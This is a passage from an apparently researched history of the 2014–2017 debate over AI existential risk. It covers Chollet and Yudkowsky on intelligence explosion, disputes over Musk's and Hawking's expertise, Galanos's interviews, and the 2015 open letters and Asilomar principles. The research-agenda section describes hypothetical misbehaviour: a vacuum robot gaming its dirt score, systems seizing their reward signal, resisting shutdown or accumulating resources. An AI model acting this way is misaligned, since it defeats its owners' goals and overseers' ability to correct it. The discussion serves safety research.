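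Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially, so bottlenecks evidently do not always stop growth. He argued that the abilities of many brains don't simply add up, since Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of players who coordinated over the internet. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's program, which surpassed everything humanity had learned about Go after three days of playing against itself. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, AI might progress fifty times faster, even after allowing for experiments that would not speed up.

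These replies vary in strength. An economy can grow exponentially at a few per cent a year, which is too slow to call an explosion. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for the outside world, whereas a chemist has to wait for the experiment. The fiftyfold figure is a guess. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress looked linear. He blamed bureaucracy, which he did not expect to slow a single unified machine, but he offered no evidence for either claim. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet about geniuses but not about science, which he thought had been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more.

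Chollet did not show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky said he was only testing Chollet's arguments, and his reply did not show that an explosion is likely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) later made a more modest claim than Chollet's title, and one much harder to dismiss, that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not adequately supported. Scientific American reports that AI already runs code on itself and improves itself in narrow domains, without the runaway that Good described. Chollet and Yudkowsky were arguing about this loop, but its existence does not show whether further improvements will get harder as fast as AI gets better at making them.

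Even if Chollet were entirely right about the intelligence explosion, that would rule out only one route to catastrophe. An explosion matters to Bostrom's case because it would give one machine a runaway lead. Russell's argument about badly specified objectives does not involve one, since a machine that took fifty years to develop could still have the wrong objective.

Computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require, seems to offer a firmer limit. For some problems, every known method that guarantees an exact answer can take a number of steps that doubles with each added yes-or-no choice. Ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices, and one a million times faster about twenty more. If no better method exists, the same limit would apply to a superintelligence.

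The limit is real, but there is no reason to think it lies near human ability. People face it too, and they built aircraft and nuclear weapons by accepting approximate answers and working on cases easier than the worst. A machine would only have to do this better than people do. Yudkowsky called the mistake "bounded, therefore harmless" and gave the example of a supernova, which is dangerous even though its heat is finite.

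Barak drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same branch of mathematics. Alongside the hard problems of complexity theory, he cited Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. He concluded that we can build machines whose behaviour we cannot predict. He dismissed talk of machine consciousness and of computers as a new species. But he wrote that he was "with the alarmists" in worrying about the release of technology that nobody can fully predict and that could do very great harm.

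## Objections to the speakers and their expertise

Some critics objected that Musk, Hawking and Gates did not build AI and so had no standing to warn about it, though most of the published rebuttals were about machines rather than the speakers. Critics also thought the alarm could do damage even if nobody built a dangerous machine. It could raise expectations so high that funders would later lose patience, as they had in the AI winters. It could also bring bad regulation or draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing.

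These objections are unusually direct evidence on whether the speakers' fame helped or hurt. A researcher who complained about Hawking's qualifications was reacting to Hawking, while one who rejected the orthogonality thesis might have rejected it from anyone. The objections do not show that Bostrom was wrong, since an unqualified person can make a sound argument and a true warning can have bad effects.

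### Who counts as an expert

In May 2015, the writer Ramez Naam opened Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* by pointing out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and, as far as he knew, had never worked substantially with AI. He then quoted four AI researchers who played down the danger: Etzioni, LeCun, Ng, and Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University. Naam acknowledged that he was not an AI researcher either, though he had managed AI researchers for years and knew Gates from his time at Microsoft.

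Journalists had already drawn the same contrast. *Popular Science* set Musk's "spooky stories" against the views of "genuine A.I. researchers". The reporter who interviewed Ng for Fusion (later renamed Splinter) wrote that you could practically hear Ng facepalming when people like Musk or Hawking talked about AI wiping out the human race. Scott Alexander quoted both passages in his reply to Naam on Slate Star Codex.

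In these articles the writers emphasize credentials much more than the researchers do. Of the four people in the Marginal Revolution article, only LeCun mentioned them. He said, without naming anyone, that most people who ask what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself and removing its safeguards were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists". The other three talked about machines. Ng said that most people he spoke to did not think they were on a path to sentience, and Littman dismissed the idea of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". Naam said that nobody would want a self-driving car that had its own opinions and might ask for a raise.

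Russell had explained six months earlier that the danger he and Bostrom described does not require a conscious machine. So Naam reported real expert opinion, but much of it was about a different fear, which a reader who only counted the experts on each side would not have noticed.

Practitioners sometimes criticized the speaker. In 2014, Brooks complained about prominent people who were in tech but not in AI. Blunter examples came in 2018, after the former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warned in *The Atlantic* that human society was unprepared for AI. The sociologist Vassilis Galanos quotes some of the replies in his doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Etzioni asked whether Dr Kissinger would like to hear his thoughts on the Vietnam War. LeCun wrote that people used to holding power were "trying to maintain their diminishing control over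 things", and that they worried about robots taking over because taking over was their own job. Neither reply, as Galanos quotes it, addresses Kissinger's arguments.

The objection is fair up to a point. Hawking's and Musk's best-known remarks contained almost no argument, so listeners had little to judge them by except the speaker's reputation, and it was reasonable to ask what that reputation was for. The anthropologist Beth Singler thought that Musk and the other famous "AI experts" had charisma in Max Weber's sense, meaning authority that rests on people's belief in someone's exceptional gifts. But Singler (2018), in *29 Scientists*, also argued that counting only people who build AI as experts would lose valuable work from anthropology, philosophy and sociology. Others had described her as an AI expert too, although she builds no AI and studies what people think about machines that might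 think.

People who build AI systems know best what those systems can do, but it is less clear that they are good at forecasting. The study Brooks himself cited found that experts predicted human-level AI no differently from non-experts. Building AI also doesn't teach anyone how seriously to take an unlikely disaster, a complaint the philosopher Huw Price later made about well-qualified commentators on AI. According to Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the worse a failure would be in any hazardous activity, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred can honestly say that he does not expect one, but few passengers would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

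The practitioners' knowledge still matters under Price's rule. People can imagine any number of catastrophes, and some are far more likely than others. Telling a one-in-a-hundred danger from a one-in-a-billion danger in AI takes, in part, technical knowledge of how such systems work and fail, which Musk and Hawking did not have.

### Alexander's counter-list

Alexander's answer to Naam was a list of his own. He complained on Slate Star Codex that Naam had quoted "the same couple of cherry-picked AI researchers as all the other stories" and had not asked whether others disagreed. His rule was to include only the most prestigious researchers: full professors at good schools with many highly cited papers, or very well respected scientists at big companies. They had to work in AI and machine learning, and to have made several strong statements in favour of a near-term singularity, extreme risk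 from superintelligence, or both. ("Singularity" is a loose name for the point at which machines outstrip people and change becomes very rapid.)

The ten living people who qualified were Russell, David McAllester, Hans Moravec, Shane Legg, Steve Omohundro, Murray Shanahan, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Richard Sutton and Andrew Davison. Alexander also included Turing and Good, who were dead. It is a distinguished list. Sutton, for example, co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward. He told a conference that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within his audience's lifetimes, that such machines "will not be under our control", and that society needed legal and political arrangements to make sure this went well.

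But people who expected rapid progress qualified under the rule whether or not it frightened them. Moravec thought intelligent robots would be humanity's evolutionary heirs, and he welcomed the prospect. Alexander's evidence for Moravec and Shanahan came largely from Amazon's descriptions of their books. Schmidhuber said only that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable", then described a kind of self-improving program that might keep its original goals. Alexander also thanked people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations that promoted safety research, for their help with the post.

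Neither list can show what most AI researchers thought. Suppose there were 1,000 prominent AI researchers in 2015. A view held by only 2 per cent of them would still have had 20 supporters, more than the ten worried researchers on Alexander's list or the four unworried ones in Naam's article. Alexander's list does refute the claim he was answering, that no real expert was concerned.

Two remarks in the Slate Star Codex post are better evidence of the subject's standing than the length of the list. Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, prefaced his views by saying he hoped he still belonged in "proper scientific circles". Russell reported that senior people who had never publicly shown concern privately thought the field should take the issue very seriously. His report is weak evidence, because he was campaigning for the cause and named no one. But if he was right,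 public statements understated how many researchers were worried, and an anonymous survey would be a better guide than any list.

Commenters found another weakness. One compared AI researchers who believe in superintelligence to astrophysicists who believe in microbes on Mars, arguing that people who are optimistic about a thing are more likely to make a career of it. Alexander replied that nobody could consistently dismiss the researchers as biased and the outsiders as ignorant, because that would rule out ever trusting anyone. Another reader answered that both groups might well be untrustworthy, for different reasons. The second reader was right about the logic. If neither group can be trusted, the only option is to examine the arguments, and neither list helps with that.

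Alexander thought the two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. LeCun, whom he called probably the most vocal sceptic, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines", as bioethics panels did before genetic engineering was in wide use. Horvitz, another supposed sceptic, said that expecting one of his virtual receptionists to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747, but he also said the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. In Alexander's summary, both sides wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem, and neither wanted panic or bans.

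That describes LeCun and Horvitz well, but not Ng, who thought policy makers were already wasting resources on an imaginary threat. It also makes the worried side sound more modest than Musk was two years later.

If Alexander was right about LeCun and Horvitz, the famous names may have made a mild disagreement look like a bitter one. An experiment could test this by giving matched groups of researchers the same warning, attributed to Hawking in one group, to Russell in another and to nobody in a third. Lists of quotations can't test it, because by May 2015 everyone quoted had heard the argument and the names together.

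### Were practitioners missing from the debate?

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) investigated the complaint about expertise by compiling a chronology of press warnings from 2014 to 2018 and tracing their influence on government documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He concluded that prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs, whose knowledge of AI was "questionable", had systematically shaped the picture of AI as an existential threat, while experts were largely absent. He recommended that governments bring AI experts into policymaking. In a talk the same year, *AI hype and experts*, Galanos (2019) extended the criticism to Bostrom's book, which he thought relied on data that were suspicious "in terms of expertise".

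Even if a chronology shows that a government document quoted Hawking's warning, it cannot show that the warning changed the policy. Civil servants may quote a famous physicist to make an introduction more interesting and take their recommendations from somebody else.

Experts were not "absent" from the public debate. Brooks, Etzioni, Ng and LeCun had all given their views in print or in interviews by early 2015, and Russell had argued the other side. In his thesis, Galanos mentions several practitioners who took part, although he presents them as late exceptions. He treats Russell as a specialist who allied himself with Hawking, and suggests that some specialists who worked with famous commentators wanted a share of their glory. He admits that such alliances are hard to interpret without knowing each person's interests. Russell had at least as good a claim to expertise as anyone who dismissed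 the risk, so counting him as an ally of the outsiders makes the experts look scarcer than they were.

The claim holds up better as a claim about who got heard. Russell, a practitioner, helped write the May 2014 article in The Independent, but the headline named only Hawking. Kissinger's article circulated widely in French, Spanish and German, and Scotland's First Minister recommended it, while the researchers' sarcastic replies mostly reached people who followed AI. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge also complained that researchers had not informed the debate. LeCun's reply to Kissinger gave a reason for this, which was that serious scientists avoid speculating about the future to protect their credibility.

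On 24 May 2016, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held the first hearing of its inquiry into robotics and AI. According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the chair, Nicola Blackwood, first mentioned Musk, who had called developing AI "summoning the demon". She then asked Nick Jennings, an AI researcher on the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, what a realistic expectation would be. Jennings told her that narrow AI was already in everyday use and that general AI of the kind in films was "an extremely long way away". The panel also included the head of a robotics centre, the chair of the national research councils, and Stephen Muggleton, who spoke for the AAAI.

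Musk's remark about a demon influenced the hearing's opening question, which Jennings, a practitioner, answered. The exchange then became more technical. The MP Jim Dowd asked whether people were right to fear creating something they could not control, and then how anyone could check a system that keeps learning. Jennings said that engineers could now largely prove safety properties of fixed software if they were willing to pay for it. For systems that adapt, he said, nobody really knew how to do this in general, "which is why basic research is needed". Jennings thought general AI was very remote, yet he was asking for a form of safety research. Musk should not be credited with this, because Jennings could have made the same point about any self-driving car.

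In its October 2016 report on AI, an Obama White House committee sided with the practitioners. It accepted what it took to be the consensus among industry experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. The committee thought the best way to prepare for those long-term risks was to work on the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems while also supporting longer-term research. Horvitz and LeCun had been making a similar argument.

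Politicians and advisers have remembered the famous names better than the earlier researchers. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who became a chief AI ethics officer in 2014, told parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that hardly anyone was considering such questions then except Hawking and a few others, including herself. Her account leaves out the 2009 AAAI panel and Legg's thesis, among much else. In October 2025 the committee's chair, David Alton, opened a session by quoting Hawking together with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (Alton (2025), in *Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). By then a politician could quote an AI researcher alongside Hawking, and the objection about expertise had lost most of its force.

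### Regulation and the quarrel of July 2017

In a speech to American governors in July 2017, Musk proposed that a regulator act before any harm occurred and slow every company at once. According to Galanos, Brooks called this nonsensical because nobody could foresee the scenario the rules were supposed to prevent.

This is a good objection to detailed rules. A legislator can't write a safety standard for a machine that nobody can describe, and rules based on guesses might have hampered useful products without making anyone safer. The objection is weaker against Musk's point about timing, because a government could have acted on that point without restricting any product, for example by hiring people who understood the technology.

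Don Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, began *Apocalyptomania* with the words "Elon Musk is wrong" and complained that people who give this warning rarely spell out the argument. He then reconstructed it from the futurist Ray Kurzweil's singularity, after which super-smart machines decide to keep humans as pets or exterminate them. Russell's version, in which a machine makes no such decision and only pursues a badly written objective, had been available for more than two years. Howard can hardly be blamed for answering the version Musk had made famous, but the episode shows one drawback of having a celebrity present the case.

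Eight days after the speech, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, took a question about Musk's views during a live broadcast. He said he did not understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios, and that he found doing so rather irresponsible. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

The press covered a quarrel between two billionaires, Musk and Zuckerberg, neither of whom had done AI research. Zuckerberg employed LeCun and many other AI researchers, and Musk had helped to found OpenAI. Musk was making the same objection to Zuckerberg that practitioners had been making to Musk. Both men also had businesses that depended on AI and on how governments treated it. Their quarrel is poor evidence of researchers' opinions, and it probably made the subject look more like a contest between personalities.

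Some critics thought the tone was the main problem. One, in a Slate article that Alexander quoted on Slate Star Codex, agreed with Musk that scientists and policymakers should work together soberly, but doubted that talk of demons would help them do it. Alexander noticed that sceptics kept arguing that banning AI research would be foolish. The leading outsiders had not asked for a ban, and in 2014 Musk had wanted only some oversight. The worry had more basis after Musk's speech to the governors, since a researcher might reasonably fear a regulator with the power to slow everyone down.

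Not everyone who knew the field feared regulation. At the Commons hearing, Philip Nelson, who chaired the research councils, expected AI to need standards and regulation as it developed, and pointed out that people fly happily because they know an authority investigates every accident (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee). Jennings thought Britain had handled embryo research well, through an early public inquiry and then a dedicated authority, but had handled genetically modified crops badly because it engaged the public too late. He therefore wanted public discussion of AI to start immediately, even though he thought general AI was remote, which put him close to Musk on timing.

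### Hype and the fear of another collapse

LeCun was worried about hype before any of the famous warnings. In a 2013 post that the Slate article quoted, he wrote that "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades." He explained how hype does this damage in a 2015 interview, which Galanos quotes. The description of deep learning he liked least was that it works just like the brain. He argued that funding agencies, investors and customers who believe this will expect machines as powerful as the brain, and that the money may disappear again when the machines are not.

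On both occasions LeCun was complaining about people who oversold AI. Musk and Hawking were warning about it, but a warning can also oversell AI, because anyone who hears from Hawking that it could end the human race may well conclude that it is already very capable.

There is little sign, though, that alarm has ever caused a funding collapse. Earlier collapses followed promises, many of them made by researchers. People often blame the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who wrote a damning report on British AI in 1973, for the cuts that followed. A retired specialist who had been a visiting fellow in Edinburgh in 1972 told Galanos that he thought this was exaggerated. He said researchers had made predictions in their grant applications, "not out of dishonesty, but out of excitement", and then found the problems much harder than expected. Rival groups also disparaged each other, and in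 his opinion Lighthill made clever use of that.

No collapse followed the warnings of 2014 to 2018 either. Galanos cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that venture capital and private equity firms put $5 billion to $8 billion into AI in 2016, more than three times as much as in 2013. He suggests that the warnings may have worked as advertising, and cites marketing research in which bad publicity raised sales of little-known products by making people aware of them. However, he has no measurements of this effect for AI, and deep learning's results would have attracted investors anyway.

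Galanos's interviews with 25 AI specialists, conducted between 2017 and 2020, are the best evidence of how people in the field experienced hype. Nineteen of the specialists belonged to a single AI and robotics centre run by two British universities, and they recommended most of the others. Nine were professors, 16 had strong ties to industry and four were women. Galanos began by pretending to know very little about the field's history so that they would explain it in their own words. He gave them pseudonyms. His chapter on promises draws on 14 of the interviews, mostly with people who had at least 20 years' experience.

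Several researchers said that hype distorted their work, and they mostly blamed the funding system. A roboticist described a psychologist who wanted to try a small desktop robot with autistic children. The roboticist's group advised the psychologist not to promise speech recognition, because it did not work on children's voices. But the proposal first had to win an internal competition, and the reviewers, who were social scientists, would not approve it without speech interaction. "Researchers", the roboticist said, "have to overpromise or they don't get funded." A specialist in construction engineering said that reviewers would now reject a proposal for traditional machine learning because it wasn't AI.

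Others had benefited from the excitement. A researcher who builds conversational systems said it brought in lots of students, which was "great for us". Another had tried to sell an AI-run investment fund to wealthy families and fund managers in 2007 and 2008 and had found it very hard. Ten years later, he said with some exaggeration, anyone with AI in a business plan could get money instantly.

The specialists disagreed about what would come next. One feared another AI winter, because people in every industry were almost betting on AI to solve their problems and would be disillusioned. Another expected only a gradual slowdown, citing the late arrival of self-driving cars and the biases and opacity of deep learning. He also defended the grand predictions of AI's founders as "motivational statements" meant to make others want to join in, and said politicians had mistaken them for forecasts.

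Galanos's list of interview questions included one on how interviewees felt about Musk's and Hawking's concerns, but his chapter on promises quotes no direct answer to it. The roboticist came closest when she said that she hoped to build a useful household robot, which was not on the horizon, and could do without "visions of robots taking over the world". The specialists attributed the hype to deep learning's results, robots in factories, computing power and science fiction, and when explaining who suffered from it, they talked about grant reviewers and disappointed customers. In the answers he quotes, nobody reports losing money, students or standing because of an outsider's warning.

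Galanos's interviews count against the fear of a backlash, though not decisively. He quotes selected passages and does not count how many people held each view. Most of his interviewees worked at one centre in one country, and few had any reason to notice how the small field of safety research was doing, so they could easily have missed harm to its reputation.

### Attention to present harms

Ng had argued that talk of evil AI distracted people from job losses. In the passage that Marginal Revolution quoted, Littman worried instead about trading algorithms that crash the economy and power grids that overreact to fluctuations and black out large areas. He thought such worries should play "a central role" in the development of new systems. These are also failures of control, so Littman endorsed a near-term version of safety research even though he dismissed the outsiders' scenario.

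Researchers who studied discrimination raised a different objection. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, counted six Black people among an estimated 8,500 attendees at the main machine learning conference in 2016. In a Facebook post afterwards, she wrote that she was worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community", not about machines taking over the world. She argued that a small and unrepresentative group was building AI, and that the technology would benefit a few people and harm a great many. Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, found one such harm in face-analysis software, which worked poorly on darker-skinned people, especially women. Galanos reads Gebru's post as a sign that the field's expectations were moving away from existential threats.

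Ng thought outsiders were frightening the public about a field that was basically sound, whereas Gebru thought something was wrong with the field itself. She had no interest in defending practitioners' authority against Musk, and her complaint would apply equally to a practitioner like Russell who worried about superintelligence. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) still names her among the scholars who criticise the existential risk narrative in the popular media.

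The distraction argument holds only if attention to one problem reduces attention to the other. That is plausible for newspaper space and a minister's schedule, but less obvious for research, because the two kinds of work drew on different people and often on different funders. The dates don't suggest that one crowded out the other. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016. In July of that year, the White House co-hosted the symposium that led to the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects. Gebru and Rediet Abebe held the first Black in AI workshop in 2017. This all happened while Musk's and Hawking's warnings were at their most prominent. Work on present harms might have grown faster without those warnings, but nobody can say by how much.

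Elon Musk's warnings may have made Google less open about a present use of AI. In 2017 the company was negotiating to join Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In an email that later leaked, Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer vision researcher then at Google Cloud, welcomed the contract but urged colleagues to avoid "at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" in the publicity. She wrote that weaponised AI was red meat to the media and reminded them of Musk's comment about AI causing a third world war. She also gave other reasons, including the privacy disputes Google was already fighting, so the company might have kept quiet even without Musk's comment.

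## Open letters and statements by professional leaders

In December 2014 Oren Etzioni published his rebuttal of Musk and Hawking. A month later all three signed an open letter on AI research, as did Yann LeCun and the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI. Practitioners also signed a letter on autonomous weapons in July 2015 and a list of principles in 2017, and a current and a former president of AAAI wrote their own assessment. These texts reflect the profession's views better than any single rebuttal, but it is hard to tell what their signers agreed on.

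### The meeting in Puerto Rico

The January letter came out of a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organiser was the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark had helped to found. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped to pay for it. About 70 researchers came, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the institute had been planning the event for at least six months. Planning must therefore have begun by early July 2014, well before Musk's remark about demons or Hawking's BBC interview, so neither can have prompted the meeting. The May 2014 article may have played a part, since Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who had co-written it, both sat on the meeting's scientific committee.

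The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of that committee, eight of them AI researchers. The committee gave superintelligence one of the five half-day sessions, on the Sunday afternoon, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Three of its four speakers were outsiders (Bostrom, Musk and Tallinn), and the fourth was Bart Selman. The other sessions were an opening overview and discussions of the economics of automation, the route to human-level AI, and law and ethics. The guests included economists, lawyers, a hedge fund partner and an adviser to a philanthropic foundation, according to the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015). A researcher with no interest in superintelligence could easily have found reasons to go.

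The organisers invited no reporters and asked guests not to repeat what others said, so the only evidence of the mood comes from what a few guests wrote or said afterwards. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) gives the most enthusiastic account. Its author had arrived expecting to answer objections, but found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead". He called the meeting the turning point for the whole subject. Selman, who was also there, told Popular Science that a person could worry about superintelligence, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought it a job for "a few people", much as a few theoretical physicists might work out the effects of a cosmic cataclysm.

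MIRI published its account the day before a fundraiser opened, so it had a strong incentive to describe a breakthrough. But the two men do not really contradict each other. Selman could have joined a consensus that challenges lie ahead without accepting the much stronger claim that superintelligent machines are dangerous.

### A mild letter under alarming headlines

The institute released the four-paragraph letter on 11 January. A little over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The signatories observe that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. They think the end of disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". They recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which they explain with the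 phrase "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". The signatories cite the 2009 AAAI panel as their precedent, not Bostrom's book or Hawking's article.

The list of prominent signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) opens with Russell, Thomas Dietterich (then president of AAAI), Eric Horvitz and Selman. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known figures in deep learning, are eleventh to thirteenth. Peter Norvig of Google, who wrote the standard textbook with Russell, also signed, as did DeepMind's three founders and Ilya Sutskever, then a young researcher at Google. Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th.

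News editors reversed that order. The BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* began with "Scientists including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk", gave a reasonably fair summary, and closed by repeating Hawking's warning from the previous month. Its headline was wrong, since the signatories had not pledged to rein in anything. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that might enslave mankind.

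Popular Science's writer was furious about this and called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair". Selman told him that it was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to more immediate problems, such as a mortgage company's software digging too far into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was also alarmed by the coverage. She said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people". After Musk announced a $10 million gift for safety research, the writer had to add a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

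This was one of the few cases where the famous names visibly caused problems for practitioners, who had signed a request for better engineering but came across to readers as frightened of machines. That does not seem to have deterred many people. When AAAI reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its magazine that winter, nearly 7,000 people had signed the open letter, including many AAAI Fellows.

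### What the attached agenda contained

The letter came with a much longer research agenda, which included the outsiders' argument. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities. Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The short-term part starts with questions of economics and law, such as which jobs will disappear first, who pays when a self-driving car kills someone, and whether an autonomous weapon can obey the laws of war. It then sets out four technical problems, which the long-term part revisits for far more capable machines.

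| Problem | The engineer's question | Short-term version | Long-term version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Prove that a self-driving car's software meets its specification | Keep such a proof valid for a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Write requirements that have no loopholes | Get a very capable system to learn human values and not seize control of its own reward signal |
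| Security | Can someone tamper with it? | Resist hackers | Contain a system that may itself be the attacker |
| Control | I built it wrong; can I fix it? | Pass control safely between car and driver | Build a system that does not resist being switched off |

Validity is the problem Russell had described for Edge, and the agenda illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner. Engineers who verify a system prove a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies φ, the behaviour satisfies ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the result can be bad, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirement. Suppose ψ is "collect as much dirt as possible" and the room holds 10 grams. A robot that cleans the room once scores 10, but one that keeps emptying its bin on the carpet and cleans the room 50 times scores 500, and the floor ends up no cleaner. Nobody can prove that ψ is the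 right requirement, because the owner's idea of a clean house was never written down in mathematics.

The example supported the three authors' case because a practitioner who thought Bostrom's book was fantasy could still see that the vacuum cleaner was a real engineering problem, and could study it without taking any position on superintelligence. The agenda quotes one such practitioner, Etzioni, who wrote in 1994 with Daniel Weld of the University of Washington that society would reject autonomous agents "unless we have some credible means of making them safe".

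In the long-term part, Russell and colleagues adopted Bostrom's third step almost entirely, citing him and Steve Omohundro, and asked for research on systems that would not resist shutdown or accumulate resources. They were more careful about the intelligence explosion and only quoted the 2009 panel, including its scepticism.

They justified all this by comparing it to home insurance, arguing that the chance of very capable AI need not be high, "merely nonnegligible". If a house worth $300,000 has one chance in a thousand of burning down this year, the expected loss is $300, so a premium of about that size is sensible even for an owner who is almost sure the house will stand. The argument is sound but incomplete, because an insurer pays if the house burns, whereas research done in 2015 would help only if it turned out to apply to the machines people later built. Andrew Ng's complaint that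 he did not know how to work on the problem productively was about this gap, and the comparison does not answer it. The table is a better answer, because it lists things to work on.

Russell and colleagues also mentioned, without naming anyone, that people had called the agenda and its concerns "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". The remark shows that they expected some of their colleagues to see safety research as an attack on the field.

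### What a signature can show

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales and an early signatory, explained his position within the week in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (Walsh, 2015). He wrote that AI that might threaten society was probably still some way off. Researchers had been saying "another 30 or 40 years" for the past 30 or 40 years, and he repeated that estimate. He thought climate change was more urgent, and within AI he was more concerned about weapons and jobs. He also described the letter as a response to Hawking's and Musk's concerns, although the date when planning began and the precedent the letter cites cast some doubt on that account.

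Other signatories were even less worried. At the end of January, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) cited LeCun, Bengio and the two founders of the AI company Vicarious as evidence against the alarm. All four had signed the letter. The writer concluded that Vicarious was not even considering superintelligence.

A signature on this letter is very weak evidence of whether the signer feared superintelligence. Suppose that 95 per cent of the researchers who feared it would have signed if asked, and that 90 per cent of those who didn't fear it would have signed too. A signature then multiplies the odds that the signer feared it by 95/90, or about 1.06. These figures are invented, but the true ones can't have been very different, because hardly anyone in the field would refuse to say that AI systems should do what we want. There is also no record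 of who declined. Neither Ng nor Rodney Brooks is on the list of prominent names, which could mean that they objected, that nobody asked them, or that they are among the thousands of other signatories.

The signatures are better evidence about the subject's reputation. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio put their names on the same list as Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the famous warnings had made the whole subject disreputable, the three could easily have declined to sign. Signing took little courage, since the text was mild and the field's own leaders headed the list, but it does count against the idea that practitioners wanted nothing to do with the people giving the warnings.

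### Weapons in 2015, principles in 2017

In July 2015 practitioners signed a much stronger letter, which Russell and Walsh presented at IJCAI in Buenos Aires. It called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. The January agenda had left open both whether to ban such weapons and whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to enforce a ban. GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) credits Russell with the idea for the letter, though Musk and Hawking again came first in the report.

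The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) made its case without drawing on Bostrom. It argued that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". Because they need no rare materials, once a major power built them, others would mass-produce them cheaply, and they would reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The letter also gave a professional reason, saying that most AI researchers did not want others to "tarnish their field" by building such weapons and provoking a public backlash against AI in general. Critics of Musk and Hawking feared a similar backlash from talk of killer machines.

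Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that the letter launched with the support of more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 14 current or past presidents of their societies. These signatures are better evidence of researchers' views than the January ones because a reasonable researcher could refuse to sign. The American roboticist Ron Arkin, for example, had agreed to argue against a ban in a debate that Walsh organised for AAAI's January conference. However, the signatures are evidence only of views about weapons. Walsh later said he was worried about the "stupid AI" that armies would field, which could not tell soldiers from civilians. The letter shows that practitioners were willing to raise a public alarm alongside Musk when they thought the danger was close.

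The Asilomar principles of January 2017 are the nearest thing to a collective endorsement of the outsiders' concern. They came out of the Future of Life Institute's second conference, held at the place in California where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. Staff compiled a draft list from published reports and revised it after surveying the guests in advance. Small groups then argued over the wording, and the institute kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported (Future of Life Institute, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*, 2017). Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, said in Gizmodo's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* that the exercise was about setting standards for a field with "no cohesive identity".

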